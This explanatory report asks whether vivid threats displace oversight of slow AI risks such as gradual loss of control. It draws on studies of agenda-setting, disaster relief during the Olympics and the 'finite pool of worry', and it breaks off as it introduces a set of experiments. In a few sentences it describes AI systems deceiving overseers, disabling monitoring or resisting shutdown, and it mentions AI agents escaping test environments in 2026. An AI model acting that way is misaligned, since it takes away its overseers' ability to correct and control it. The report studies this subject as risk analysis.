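# Competing Threats and the Oversight of Slower AI Risks

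## Limited attention and what counts as displacement

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do and how people use them, and limiting the harm that may follow. Government institutes, security agencies and AI companies all do some of this work, but none can do as much as it might want to, because skilled staff, money, legal powers and leaders' time are limited. Together, these resources make up an organisation's oversight capacity, which it has to divide among many risks at once.

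The risks differ in how easily people notice them. If criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, there is a victim, a date and probably a police inquiry. If the same hospital's doctors rely a little more on AI advice each year, and practise their own judgement a little less, no single day stands out. Salience is how strongly a threat stands out to people at a given moment, whatever its true size. The question is whether a more salient threat can reduce the oversight of a slower one, and how anyone would know.

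After an alarming incident, an agency may move staff to the new threat, hire more people, do both, or change little except what its director says in speeches. Some of these changes would have happened without the incident, and where staff did move, that may have been the right decision.

### Why attention is scarce in government

A large government deals with many subjects at once, yet its attention is still scarce. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain this with a distinction from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions with limited time and mental capacity. Some organisations work in parallel, on many matters simultaneously, while others work serially, on one or a few at a time. In the United States, separate communities of experts, made up of agency officials, congressional committees and interest groups, work in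 parallel on thousands of issues. Congress and the presidency work serially when they take up an issue in public. The experts mostly make small adjustments, and major changes tend to come when an issue reaches Congress or the presidency.

An office that examines a slow risk does not need the president's attention every week, and it may continue its work while Washington is focused on something else. But it depends on top leaders for a new law, a larger budget or a wider mandate, and during a crisis those leaders can also reassign its staff. Political scientists call Congress's move from handling many issues at once to handling one at a time the "serial shift". They know less about how that shift affects which issues come up next, according to *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024).

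*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examines what happens when issues compete for policymakers' attention. A warning of a given strength may lead to action in a year with few competing issues but not in a year with many. Lawmakers busy with tax fairness are liable to overlook a decline in public health services. By the time they turn to public health, it may need major repair, and problems will have built up in the management of public lands. Since nobody can weigh every problem against every other, policymakers use emotion as a shortcut and focus on the issues that most anger voters and organised groups. As a result, government responds late to some signals and too strongly to others.

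Jones and Baumgartner's sharpest example is terrorism. More Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than died in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from a proposal to move money from homeland security to traffic safety. Jones and Baumgartner see this as a refusal to make a trade-off explicit. The comparison is a little unfair, because one month's death count leaves out what the attackers might do next. A government may reasonably spend more against an enemy who is making plans than against a hazard that stays roughly constant. Deciding how to divide the effort, in this case or any other, requires considering more than past harm.

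Issues often reach the top of the agenda because of a particular event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the usual definition of a focusing event in 1997, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, it causes harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for instance, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Birkland nonetheless prefers the term "potential focusing events", because many disasters have little effect and nobody can tell beforehand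 which ones will have more.

Public interest in a problem also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages: a problem exists but the public ignores it; people discover it with alarm and expect a quick solution; they realise what a solution would cost; interest declines; and the problem then gets only occasional attention for a long time. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea against 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, merger or abolition of an office. Activity in almost every field was concentrated in a peak decade, but it did not fall back to its old level afterwards. In fields that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Reorganisations are a rough measure of effort,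 since an office may have five employees or five thousand. Still, the finding gives some reason for hope about slow risks, because a burst of interest can leave behind an institution that keeps working after public interest fades.

### Misuse and two kinds of loss of control

Three kinds of AI risk fit this pattern to different degrees. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through hacking or fraud. In active loss of control, AI systems act against or around human oversight, in a single incident or on a large scale. In gradual loss of control, people hand decisions to AI step by step until they can no longer steer or reverse the result.

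The distinction between active and gradual loss of control follows the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. The report treats "malicious use" as a separate category. Its section on loss of control covers active scenarios, in which AI systems might deceive their overseers, disable monitoring or resist shutdown. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that human control weakens without any AI system working against it. A separate section on human autonomy covers part of that subject.

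In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat the speed of the loss as separate from whether the AI system actively undermines its overseers. An AI system might work against them for years, while a passive loss might take only weeks if a government in a crisis hands over important decisions. Gradual loss of control is both passive and slow.

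In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated power grab by an AI system. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and states need the taxes that workers pay. If AI does more of the work, these systems need people less and people have less power to steer them. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that does not. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can spend their new wealth on influencing law and public opinion, which makes further change harder to resist.

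Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice and stop their gradual loss of influence. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows fast and people may live well, while their say in what it produces shrinks towards nothing. This forecast is based on incentives. It depends on AI becoming the better and cheaper choice in almost every role, and on voters and governments failing to protect people's part in the economy while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If they are right, the slow risk already had the smaller share of attention before any particular incident could take some of it away.

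*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow path with a different ending. Under its accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance weaken institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes as one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Misuse contributes to the accumulative risk, so a hacking campaign may compete with that risk for investigators while also being part of it, in which case work against the hackers would reduce both. This is much less true of the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because better defences against hackers don't change the incentives to replace people.

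Gradual loss of control meets almost none of the criteria in Birkland's definition. It is slow, and its steps are common, because organisations hand tasks to software every day. Most of these steps bring a benefit at the time, such as a cheaper service or a faster diagnosis. Any harm is spread across a whole society rather than concentrated in one town or industry. Officials and the public do not learn of it at the same time, because the signs are mostly statistics, which specialists read first. Bengio and colleagues report two such statistics. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort.

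Slow problems do reach the agenda, but usually through accumulating indicators rather than a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues give infectious disease as an example. They argue that even COVID-19, despite its enormous effect on Congress and the press, was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected it and it unfolded over months. When indicators accumulate quickly, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, their effect is close to that of a sudden disaster. A rapid series of bad figures on human dependence on AI might have the same effect. On Kasirzadeh's path, the focusing event would be the final collapse itself. Misuse and active loss of control fit the definition far more easily, as illustrated by the AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026.

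### Displacement, dilution and spillover

Suppose an office has 100 staff, 30 of whom work on a slow risk. A vivid threat brings the office more money, and its staff grows to 150. Afterwards, 20, 30, or 45 people might work on the slow risk.

A hypothetical office has 100 staff, 30 of them working on a slow risk, and grows to 150 when a vivid threat comes along. If only 20 people then work on the slow risk, the office has displaced effort. Displacement is a fall in the effort spent on one risk, caused by the rise of another. If 30 people still work on the slow risk, the office has diluted its effort, because the same number of people now make up 20 per cent of the staff instead of 30 per cent. If 45 people work on it, there is spillover, a gain for one risk from attention or capacity that another risk attracted. The slow risk still has 30 per cent of the staff, which is now 15 more people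 than before.

Much confusion comes from looking only at the share of people working on the slow risk or only at the total across all risks. A critic who looks only at the share would count 30 out of 150 as a defeat for the slow risk, while an official who looks only at the total could present 20 out of 150 as part of a record expansion. The first step is to compare the number of people working on the slow risk before and after.

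A steady headcount does not always mean that a slow risk is getting the attention it needs. If the risk is growing, a team of 30 may fall behind even if nobody leaves. Dilution can also hurt the team in ways that don't appear on a staff list, for instance when 120 colleagues now need time from the same director, lawyers and computers. A cancelled plan is even harder to see. If the office had meant to double the slow-risk team to 60 but dropped the plan after the incident, the count would stay at 30 and look like simple dilution, even though the team would have lost 30 planned posts to the vivid threat. Skills matter too, since an office can replace its most experienced analysts with beginners without changing the headcount.

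### When moving staff is a mistake

Displacement may also be the right decision, and a small calculation shows when. Suppose a vivid threat (A) and a slow one (B) each cause a loss of H/(1+n), where H is the loss if nobody works on the threat and n is the number of staff assigned to it. The first people assigned to a threat reduce the loss the most. With H at 100, one person cuts the loss from 100 to 50, while the tenth cuts it only from 10 to about 9.1.

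The office has 18 staff to divide between the two threats. The split is best when one more person would prevent the same loss on either threat, because otherwise the office could reduce the total loss by moving someone from one to the other. A small increase in n prevents loss at a rate of H/(1+n)², so at the best split 1+n is proportional to √H. If H is 100 for both threats, the office should assign 9 people to each. Each threat then causes a loss of 10, for a total of 20.

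Now an incident makes A look nine times as bad, with an H of 900. The square root of nine is three, so 1+n should be three times as large for A as for B. The two values must add up to 20, so they are 15 and 5. The office therefore moves to 14 people on A and 4 on B. Whether this shift helps depends on what the incident revealed about A.

| Staff on A and B | Total loss if A has not changed (H = 100) | Total loss if A really is nine times worse (H = 900) |
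|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 and 4 | about 26.7 | 80 |

The reallocation raises the office's total loss by a third if A has not changed, but cuts the loss from 100 to 80 if A really is nine times worse. Reallocation is therefore an error only when a threat's salience has risen more than the evidence justifies.

The loss from B doubles from 10 to 20 in both cases. The four people left on the slow risk would see the same damage whether their director had decided well or badly, so their complaints, even if accurate, could not settle which it was. Judging the move requires knowing something about A.

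The director doesn't need to be exactly right either. Taking five people off B adds 10 to the loss there. Adding them to A cuts the loss there by one-thirtieth of A's true H, so the move is better than moving nobody as long as that H is above 300. Suppose the incident made A look nine times worse when it was really four times worse. The office would have moved too many people, since about 12 on A and 6 on B would have been right, but it would still have done better than by moving nobody.

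If the office can instead hire five new people for A and keep all nine on B, the total loss is about 16.7 if A has not changed and 70 if A is nine times worse. B's share of the staff falls from a half to about two-fifths, which is dilution, but the loss from B does not rise. An office whose budget grows after an incident therefore has less excuse for moving people off the slow risk than one whose budget stays flat.

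The calculation treats staff as interchangeable, though someone who can trace a hacker may not know how to measure a society's dependence on AI. It also assumes that work on one threat never helps with the other. It covers a single moment, so it leaves out any capacity that an office permanently loses when it breaks up a team. Its main limitation is that it requires a value for H, which is mostly guesswork for a slow risk with few indicators. An office might have too few people on B for years without any incident that reveals the shortage.

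### Three questions for each case

Figures for staff, money, working hours or completed cases can show whether effort on the slower risk fell, provided they are absolute amounts and go back to before the vivid threat appeared. Speeches and strategy documents are weaker evidence, because an organisation can change what it talks about long before it changes what its people do, or without ever changing what they do.

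Timing alone does not show that a vivid threat caused the fall, because a budget cut, a new government, better pay elsewhere or an honest change of mind about the slower risk can all empty an office in the same month as an incident. A written order that moves named posts is good evidence of a cause, and so is a comparison with similar offices that the incident did not affect. Without such evidence, even detailed data may not show the cause. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together in the United States, and federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues had figures for all of these and still concluded that it was impossible to say whether the press, the public or Congress was the primary cause.

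It is hard to establish whether a fall in effort caused harm. The work may have been achieving little, and a disaster that follows a cut might have happened anyway. After a flood or an epidemic, investigators can ask what the missing staff would have done. With gradual loss of control over AI, the harm might take many years to appear, and an office that had cut its work on the problem would look prudent for most of that time.

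## Disaster relief when other news dominates

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) start from these two storms and ask whether they are part of a pattern.

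Comparing televised disasters with the rest would not show whether news coverage leads to relief. In their data, disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief, but severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. Adjusting for the numbers killed and affected cuts the gap to between 13 and 16 points, and nobody can adjust for everything an ambassador knows about local conditions. Causation may also run the other way, since officials who already want to send relief can alert reporters. Baumgartner and colleagues faced the same problem with crime in the 1960s.

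### Why the Olympic Games make a fair test

The comparison needs an event that changes the news without changing the disaster. The Olympic Games come close. Organisers fix the dates years ahead, and the Games do not affect how much damage a flood does on another continent. During the Games, the networks' evening news carried an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day, in broadcasts that mostly lasted half an hour. If disasters that strike during the Games get less relief than similar disasters at other times, differences in need cannot be the reason.

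Eisensee and Strömberg also built a broader measure called news pressure, the number of minutes that the typical broadcast gave to its first three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in October 1995, those segments took up 16 and a half minutes, the most of any day that year. News pressure varies all the time, whereas the sample contains only 18 Olympic Games. But a war or a scandal is more likely than a sporting event to keep officials busy too.

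The sample covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Relief means help from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency to reach a disaster. The office could act only after a declaration, normally by the ambassador. For most of the period, the ambassador could then spend up to $25,000 immediately. The office responded to 19 per cent of the disasters, and the networks covered roughly 10 per cent. All the comparisons adjust for country, type of disaster, month and year.

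### The cost of bad timing

Disasters during the Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to get relief. The usual relief rate is 19 per cent, so the chance of relief fell by nearly a third. News pressure had a similar effect. When the top three segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

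Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of how much news coverage raises the chance of relief. The estimate is around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, and applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because most disasters are either certain to get relief or certain not to. The United States would have sent aid after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, for example, whatever else was in the news.

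In the fitted equation, a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points. Going from the quietest news period in the sample to the busiest lowers it by just under 8 points, so a disaster in the busiest period needed almost six times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one in the quietest. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

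The result for the Olympics alone is a little suspicious. The same division gives 1.1, which would mean that a single story raises the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, and that is impossible. The figure may be due to chance, since the estimates are imprecise, but it may also mean that the Games distract officials directly as well as pushing disasters off the news. Eisensee and Strömberg reply that leaving out the four most political Summer Games does not weaken the result, and neither does leaving out the third of disasters in each year that faced the highest news pressure, although the estimates then become much less precise. For the question of crowding out, it matters less whether the Games acted through the news or by distracting officials, because either way victims lost relief for a reason unrelated to their need.

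The Olympics also took no money or staff from the relief office, so relief fell because of lost attention rather than a tighter budget. This makes the evidence unusually clear, but the Games are not a risk, so the study does not fully show one risk displacing another. Eisensee and Strömberg also looked at one disaster following another and found the opposite of fatigue. Networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. A vivid threat may therefore draw attention to similar threats and away from unrelated ones.

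### Earthquakes, droughts and food shortages

Slow disasters did much worse than sudden ones on television, as a selection of Eisensee and Strömberg's figures shows.

| Disaster | Share on the news | Share that got relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
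| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

Eisensee and Strömberg estimated the last column with an ordinary regression of news coverage on disaster type, not with the Olympics test. They adjusted for the numbers killed and affected and for country, year and month. At equal severity, a volcanic eruption was 64 percentage points more likely than a food shortage to make the news. Ten times as many deaths added only about 14 points to the chance of coverage, so a food shortage would need more than four tenfold increases in deaths, or almost 39,000 times as many, to have the same chance of coverage as an eruption.

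That number is not a reliable measure of how much editors value lives, because it comes from extending a fitted line far beyond most real disasters, and the sample contains only 38 food shortages. A change of one standard error in the food-shortage estimate would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. The ranking is more believable than the ratios, but speed explains only part of it, since floods arrive suddenly and still get far less coverage than earthquakes. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, said famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on", which plausibly explains why they rank low.

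Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that news coverage brings extra relief to victims of earthquakes and volcanoes at the expense of people in droughts, epidemics and food shortages. The relief data complicate this conclusion, because droughts got help more often than earthquakes did even though the networks hardly ever covered droughts. Droughts in the sample also killed far more people, over 18,000 on average compared with about 1,500 for earthquakes, so they might have received still more help with better coverage. But officials clearly had other ways of learning about droughts, and they acted on what they learned.

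### What governments leave out of their plans

Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, looked for crowding out across everything a government does, not just disaster relief. They used the annual speeches in which leaders in Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States set out their plans. The longest series begin in 1945, and the collection holds about 50,000 statements, which coders sorted into 19 subjects such as health, defence and the environment.

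To measure how widely a speech spreads its attention, they used entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p ln(p)

Here p is the share of the speech devoted to a subject, and the sum runs over all the subjects. Scores range from 0, for a speech on a single subject, to about 2.94, for a speech split evenly among all 19.

The spread narrowed when leaders gave more of the speech to foreign affairs, the economy, defence or the running of government. Foreign affairs had the largest effect: a speech with half its statements on that subject would score about 0.52 lower than one with none. More attention to health, education or the environment went with a wider spread. Jennings and colleagues infer that governments have a few core subjects that displace the others, and that leaders return to the others when the core subjects need less attention. They found no sign that the core subjects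 displace one another. They had expected law and crime to follow the same pattern as the core subjects, but it did not.

Part of this is arithmetic. A subject might grow by taking the same proportion from every other subject. At the entropy levels typical of these speeches, the score for the spread of attention would then fall if the subject already filled more than about a tenth of the speech, and rise if it filled less. Large subjects would therefore seem to crowd out the rest even without any special power to do so. Jennings and colleagues reject size as the whole explanation, but a single score cannot identify which subjects lost attention. The defence result is also fragile, because it disappears when the United States is removed from the sample.

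Speeches have a more basic limit as evidence about oversight. A speech can only be so long, so more time on war nearly always dilutes the attention given to something else. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1951 to 2003. Speeches followed the public's priorities most closely, and the link weakened where decisions were harder to change. A subject may vanish from a leader's speech for a year while its budget hardly changes. The narrowing is also short-lived, since only about 30 per cent of a departure from the usual spread of subjects carries over into the next year's speech.

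### Competition for public concern

Politicians respond partly to what voters worry about, and issues can compete for voters' concern too. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, followed the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. For each issue, he compared the number of stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three networks with the share of people who named it as the country's most important problem. In his model, the change in concern about an issue is the number of people its coverage draws from other issues minus the number that coverage of other issues draws away.

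Public concern about the deficit and the war changed as the model predicts. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as the military build-up intensified, while deficit news drew it back around the federal government shutdown that October. Contrary to the model, news about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, probably because, as Zhu suggests, reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. This may be the study's most useful result for slow risks, because a slower problem can gain public attention when journalists explain a vivid event as part of it.

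Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The data are also thin, with 16 polls over 48 weeks. Asking for the single most important problem also creates some competition, because a person who switches to the war has to drop the deficit even if they still worry about it. A much longer series supports the general picture. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used Gallup polls on the same question from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly compete, that some rise together, and that the balance did not change over that period.

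### Standing budgets and discretionary decisions

An ambassador decides within days whether to declare a disaster, and can do nothing. An office that oversees AI has permanent staff and often a legal duty to do certain work, and it stays in place when an event such as the Olympics dominates the news. The closest comparison is within humanitarian aid, where governments keep a small reserve for emergencies and set the rest of the budget once a year.

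Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed 30 senior officials in 16 donor countries for *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid* (2021). Those countries supplied more than 90 per cent of all humanitarian funding in 2020, according to City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021). Most officials believed that a burst of national news coverage could increase emergency aid to a crisis, even where the need did not justify it. The pressure reached them through the public, campaign groups and above all ministers, especially those who wanted publicity. They said annual budgets, which make up 70 to 90 per cent of the money, were largely unaffected because journalists and politicians took little interest in them. Some officials gave more to "forgotten crises" because the news had ignored them.

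These officials were describing their own conduct, and their accounts are open to doubt because many of them thought that news did sway the annual budgets of other governments. Still, the division makes sense, and it probably applies to an oversight office too. A law that requires a yearly assessment of some risk should protect that work during a busy news month. Choosing which new study to begin, or how to use unexpected money, is much more like the ambassador's decision. If an office examines gradual loss of control only when its director sees fit, other news can more easily displace that work.

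Donations to a new cause do not always reduce donations to others. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used tax records to study private giving after deadly tornadoes in the United States. Households in the same state but more than 20 miles from a tornado's path gave about $2 million more for each death, and charities based in those areas had no measurable losses. In an earlier version of the study, they could rule out that more than 16 per cent of the new giving came at the expense of those charities. Households can give more by spending less on themselves, but a public office cannot enlarge its own budget that way. Whether it must take money from existing work to meet a new need depends on how soon a legislature votes it more.

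A single delay also does more harm to disaster relief than to research on slower AI risks. People whose homes a flood has destroyed need help that week, and relief that arrives after the Games may be of little use to them. A study of how heavily a health service relies on AI can start a month late with little harm, which makes it easy to postpone again when the next incident comes.

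## Whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another

The polls Zhu used let each person name only one problem, so problems had to compete. Whether worry itself has a limit is a separate question. That question matters for slow risks because voters who still worry about a risk may keep supporting work on it when the news is about something else.

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", meaning that their emotional resources are limited, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Weber first used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and other researchers later applied it to climate change. The rival view is affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat makes people more anxious in general, and so more worried about other threats too. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van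 Lange, 2023) cites a 1983 study by the psychologists Johnson and Tversky as the classic evidence for this view.

For a long time, there was little direct evidence for a finite pool of worry. Ekinci and Van Lange knew of only one earlier experiment, a 2004 study with just 14 participants. Researchers showed some farmers a forecast of a very dry spring, and those farmers worried more about the climate and less about other risks than farmers who saw only information about past seasons. Surveys from the financial crisis also fit the idea, since the share of Americans who saw climate change as a very serious problem fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009. But politicians' messages about climate change also shifted in those years, which could explain the fall even if worry has no limit.

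### COVID-19 and concern about climate change

The pandemic was a much larger test. Like the Olympic Games in Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief, it began for reasons unrelated to the threat it might distract people from. But the effect of distraction is harder to isolate than in the Games study, because the pandemic also changed people's incomes, health and daily lives, any of which might affect how much they worry.

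In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who originated the hypothesis, helped to run the study.

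*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early presentation of the work, uses about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, mostly from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. When COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but reported more worry about both. People whose own worry about the virus grew also tended to worry more about climate change. Some respondents saw the two threats as similar, but this explained only part of the link. People having a bad month may also have given higher answers to every question about worry.

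Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to the virus. The pandemic was plainly causing both problems, so reporters could hardly cover it without covering them. Zhu found much the same in 1990, when war news increased concern about the recession.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that people cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the United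 Kingdom, 43 per cent chose COVID-19 and 42 per cent chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

These questions were more about beliefs than feelings, and a person can worry less about a threat while still believing it is serious. School climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia also took place in the 14 months between the surveys, and they might have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because only about 3 per cent of respondents had any family involvement in the strikes or protests, whereas the pandemic affected everyone. A third of the original sample also dropped out before the second survey, and people who cared less about the subject may have been more likely to do so.

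### Why the Twitter studies disagree

Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. Absolute counts fell too, so the share did not shrink only because people tweeted more about other subjects. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found about 8 million tweets mentioning "climate change" in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had more users by 2021.

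Facebook users behaved similarly. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on the site from August 2019 to December 2020, and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80 per cent in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again. A slow threat can therefore regain attention during another crisis, at least briefly, if it produces a disaster of its own.

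The studies agree up to this point but disagree about what the fall means. Smirnov and Hsieh found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less fearful and less angry as well as fewer, even after they adjusted for media coverage and natural disasters. They take this as support for the finite pool of worry. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and used three word lists to score emotion. Negative emotion again declined during COVID-19 surges. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

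These results may differ from the surveys because the mix of people tweeting about climate change shifted. Suppose 100 people post about climate change, 40 of them fearfully and 60 calmly. During a surge, 30 of the fearful ones and 10 of the calm ones switch to posting about the virus. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are fearful, so the fearful share falls from 40 per cent to about 17 per cent, though nobody feels differently about the climate. Word counts cannot distinguish this from a real decline in worry, but a survey that questions the same people again can, and one in Britain found almost no decline.

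Surveys have a different weakness, which is that asking people about climate change reminds them of it. Their answers measure how much they worry when prompted, but they may hardly think about it for the rest of the week. The pandemic may well have left people's judgement of the climate threat intact while greatly reducing the time they spent thinking about it. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, though it isn't settled. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

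Effects on behaviour may matter more than effects on feelings. In May 2021 Ekinci and Van Lange randomly assigned 402 British adults to read about either the threat from COVID-19 or the history of doors. The COVID-19 text raised anxiety but had no effect on pro-environmental behaviour or intentions, and a second experiment found no effect on willingness to help refugees. However, both groups had already lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so one more text about COVID-19 may have added little.

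An office that depends on attention from above can lose it even when worry about the threat it handles has not declined. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, the United States was less likely to provide disaster relief during the Olympics, even though people still thought floods were dangerous.

### The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known claim of this kind about AI is that the vivid threat of human extinction draws attention away from everyday harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Tobacco companies defended themselves by demanding more research into harms that scientists had already found. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies use a new strategy, shifting attention from the harms of their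 current products to harms that future ones might cause.

Kayser-Bril places the change in 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That March, some technology executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Such warnings made present risks look smaller and let the companies argue that only they could control what they had built. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

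Others make the charge with less emphasis on strategy. *AI and the falling sky* argues that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk diverts attention from immediate problems, such as how to share AI's benefits and risks fairly. It also warns of conflicts of interest when technology leaders lead the ethical debate. *Nature* similarly wrote in a 2023 editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," a statement *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to respond to it.

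The motive for a warning is separate from its effect, since a company might try to distract politicians and fail, or a scientist might distract them unintentionally with a sincere warning. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement of May 2023 to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but leading AI scientists also signed it, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. The main evidence that such warnings have an effect is the order of events in Brussels, but a politician can adopt a new phrase and weaken a law in the same year for unrelated reasons, such as pressure from national governments or fear of losing investment.

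Defenders of work on extreme risks reply that worries about AI mostly reinforce one another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that distraction sometimes happens but holds that people should presume claims of it are false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not decreased and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that attention to immediate harms has fallen. But AI became far more prominent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and interest in all its harms would probably have grown anyway. The increase therefore doesn't show whether attention to bias or deepfakes would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

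### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

A randomised experiment can settle whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

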